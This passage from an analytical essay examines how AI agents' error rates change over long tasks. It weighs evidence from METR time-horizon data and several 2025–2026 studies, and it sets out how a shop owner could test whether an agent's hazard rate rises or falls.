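Running the same task twice helps, because the two attempts have the same difficulty. In the example, the chance that two independent runs of a 2-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.84² and 0.16², or about 37%. If all 2-hour tasks were equally hard, it would be 25%.

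The figure of 37% is also the success rate for a single run at 4 hours. This is no accident. Under a constant rate, squaring a success rate has the same effect as doubling the task's length, and that holds for each kind of task separately, so it also holds for any mixture whose proportions don't change with length. If the rate changes within tasks, the two-run curve matches the single-run curve at a different length:

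P(both of two runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The multiplier 2^(1/k) is 2 for a constant rate, about 3.2 if k = 0.6, and about 1.4 if k = 2. A multiplier below 2 therefore points to a rising rate, and one above 2 points to a falling rate.

Zhao estimated k from two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. For the five strongest agents in the older release, the estimates based only on pairs of runs started at different times correspond to multipliers of about 1.2 to 1.35, and all five 95% intervals lie below 2. In the newer release, this comparison was possible for five of the ten strongest agents, and three of the intervals lie below 2. If agents' hazard rates clearly fell, the intervals should lie entirely above 2, but none did in the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence.

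Zhao cites another analysis of the same data, which found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under a constant rate, it would be four times shorter. This again suggests a rising rate within tasks, though the analysis was designed to measure consistency and did not address hazard rates.

The conclusion depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm:

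- Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If they share a faulty server, they agree too often and the rate seems to rise.
- The mix of difficulties must be the same at every task length.
- The true curve of success against length must be log-logistic.
- A long task must behave like a shorter one that continues.

Zhao's check for shared faults was weak. For the strongest agents in the older release, it could not rule out a correlation large enough to overturn the result, so the comparison of runs started at different times matters. The source of the human times also matters. When Zhao kept only the newer release's tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten intervals lay below 2.

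Without the last assumption, a low multiplier could also arise because tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person, even if the agent doesn't get worse during the work. Zhao, the paper's sole author, also reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, although Zhao checked the results. The proof that a curve alone can't settle the question is much more secure than the claim that rates rise, and it is enough to show that k = 0.6 doesn't imply that agents improve as they work.

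### Following errors step by step

A direct test of the constant-rate model has to observe individual steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that needs no planning. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a supplied list and add it to a running total. If every step succeeds with probability p, the half-life is ln 0.5/ln p steps, or 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

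The models did not keep a constant p. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

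Only the test with an all-correct history measures a hazard rate, because the other histories already contain a failure. It shows that the rate rises with length for these models. After the first mistake, errors in the history make recovery less likely, an effect that resembles the copying that Arike and colleagues suspected of causing goal drift.

Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier errors. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. The experiment is well controlled and appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but adding numbers from a list is very different from running a shop, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

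In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks involving more realistic work in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the standard set-up, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% at 5–30 minutes, 51% at 30–120 minutes and 52% on longer tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would imply, but they reach this by assuming that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. If we measure task length by how long a human would take, success falls far more slowly than a constant rate implies. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks. Even if those all took 5 minutes and the longest all took only 120, a constant rate would predict 17% success on the longest tasks, but the model achieved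 80%.

For some of this work, the time a person needs seems to be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 actions from an agent, compared with 15–25 for programming tasks of the same length. Scores that give partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest programming tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. The study is large, but its human times are mostly estimates, and the paper gives the limit on an agent's steps as 50 in one place and 70 in another. Such a limit can cause failures on long tasks, so it can't explain why success fell so slowly.

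*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and calls this a rising hazard rate. The figures apparently include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong. If so, accuracy would fall even if the hazard rate were constant. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error is wrong. Average accuracy would still fall from 90% over the first ten steps to 60% over the last ten.

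The paper has other problems. It takes an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success after 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% could be an average of separate projections for very different models and tasks, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. The text says eight of nine models were near perfect on the shortest version of one task, but the results show seven. The tasks are synthetic and the models are old. Mittal works at Microsoft AI, which competes with some of the companies whose models the paper tests. However, the raw data are public, and the errors in the analysis matter more than the affiliation.

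### The limits of METR's measurements

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a warning it added on May 8, 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates become rough well below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

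The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR (2026). Most of the new values were still within the old intervals. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

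Human completion time may be an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty rise with human time in any pattern. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted held-out results better overall than the standard fit. For 29% of the tasks, an expert supplied the human time because METR had too few valid timings or none.

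A horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean an agent can do an employee's daily work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people it times are new to each task, so they are slower than someone who knows the job. Running a shop also requires dealing with suppliers and customers, which these tasks leave out.

### Predicting outside the fitted range

A forecaster can still learn a good deal from a simple model by fitting it to one measurement and testing it against another. Here the half-life comes from the 50% horizon, and the test is how well the model predicts the 80% horizon. The measured values in the table are from Metavert.

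| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

All three predictions are too high, which suggests that the half-life model leaves something out. If some had been too high and others too low, the forecaster could have attributed the errors to noise and kept the model.

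METR reads both horizons off the same log-logistic curve. Fitting that curve to constant-rate data could distort the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, but could not bring it below 0.25, apart from sampling error. This is because, on METR's scale, a constant-rate curve is always steeper than a log-logistic curve with β = 1, whose 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratios in the table are 0.17, 0.19 and 0.10. In Zhao's refit of the newer data, nine of the ten strongest agents have ratios below 0.25, and the tenth has a ratio just above it.

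Either a hazard rate that falls within tasks or a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce these ratios, so we can't tell from the direction of the errors what the constant-rate model is missing. If the rate falls within tasks, an owner should watch the agent most closely at the start of a job. If tasks differ in difficulty, the owner should find out which kinds the agent fails at and assign those to people.

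Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths to separate the two. For a shop agent, the owner could start simulated runs with the same stock, cash and orders, let some last 30 days and others 60 or 120, and record the day of the first serious mistake in each. If 20% of the runs go wrong in the first 30 days, then at a constant rate about 59% should have gone wrong by day 120. If only 35% have, and the same pattern appears when the owner tests several other starting positions separately, then differences in difficulty between starting positions can't explain the falling rate.
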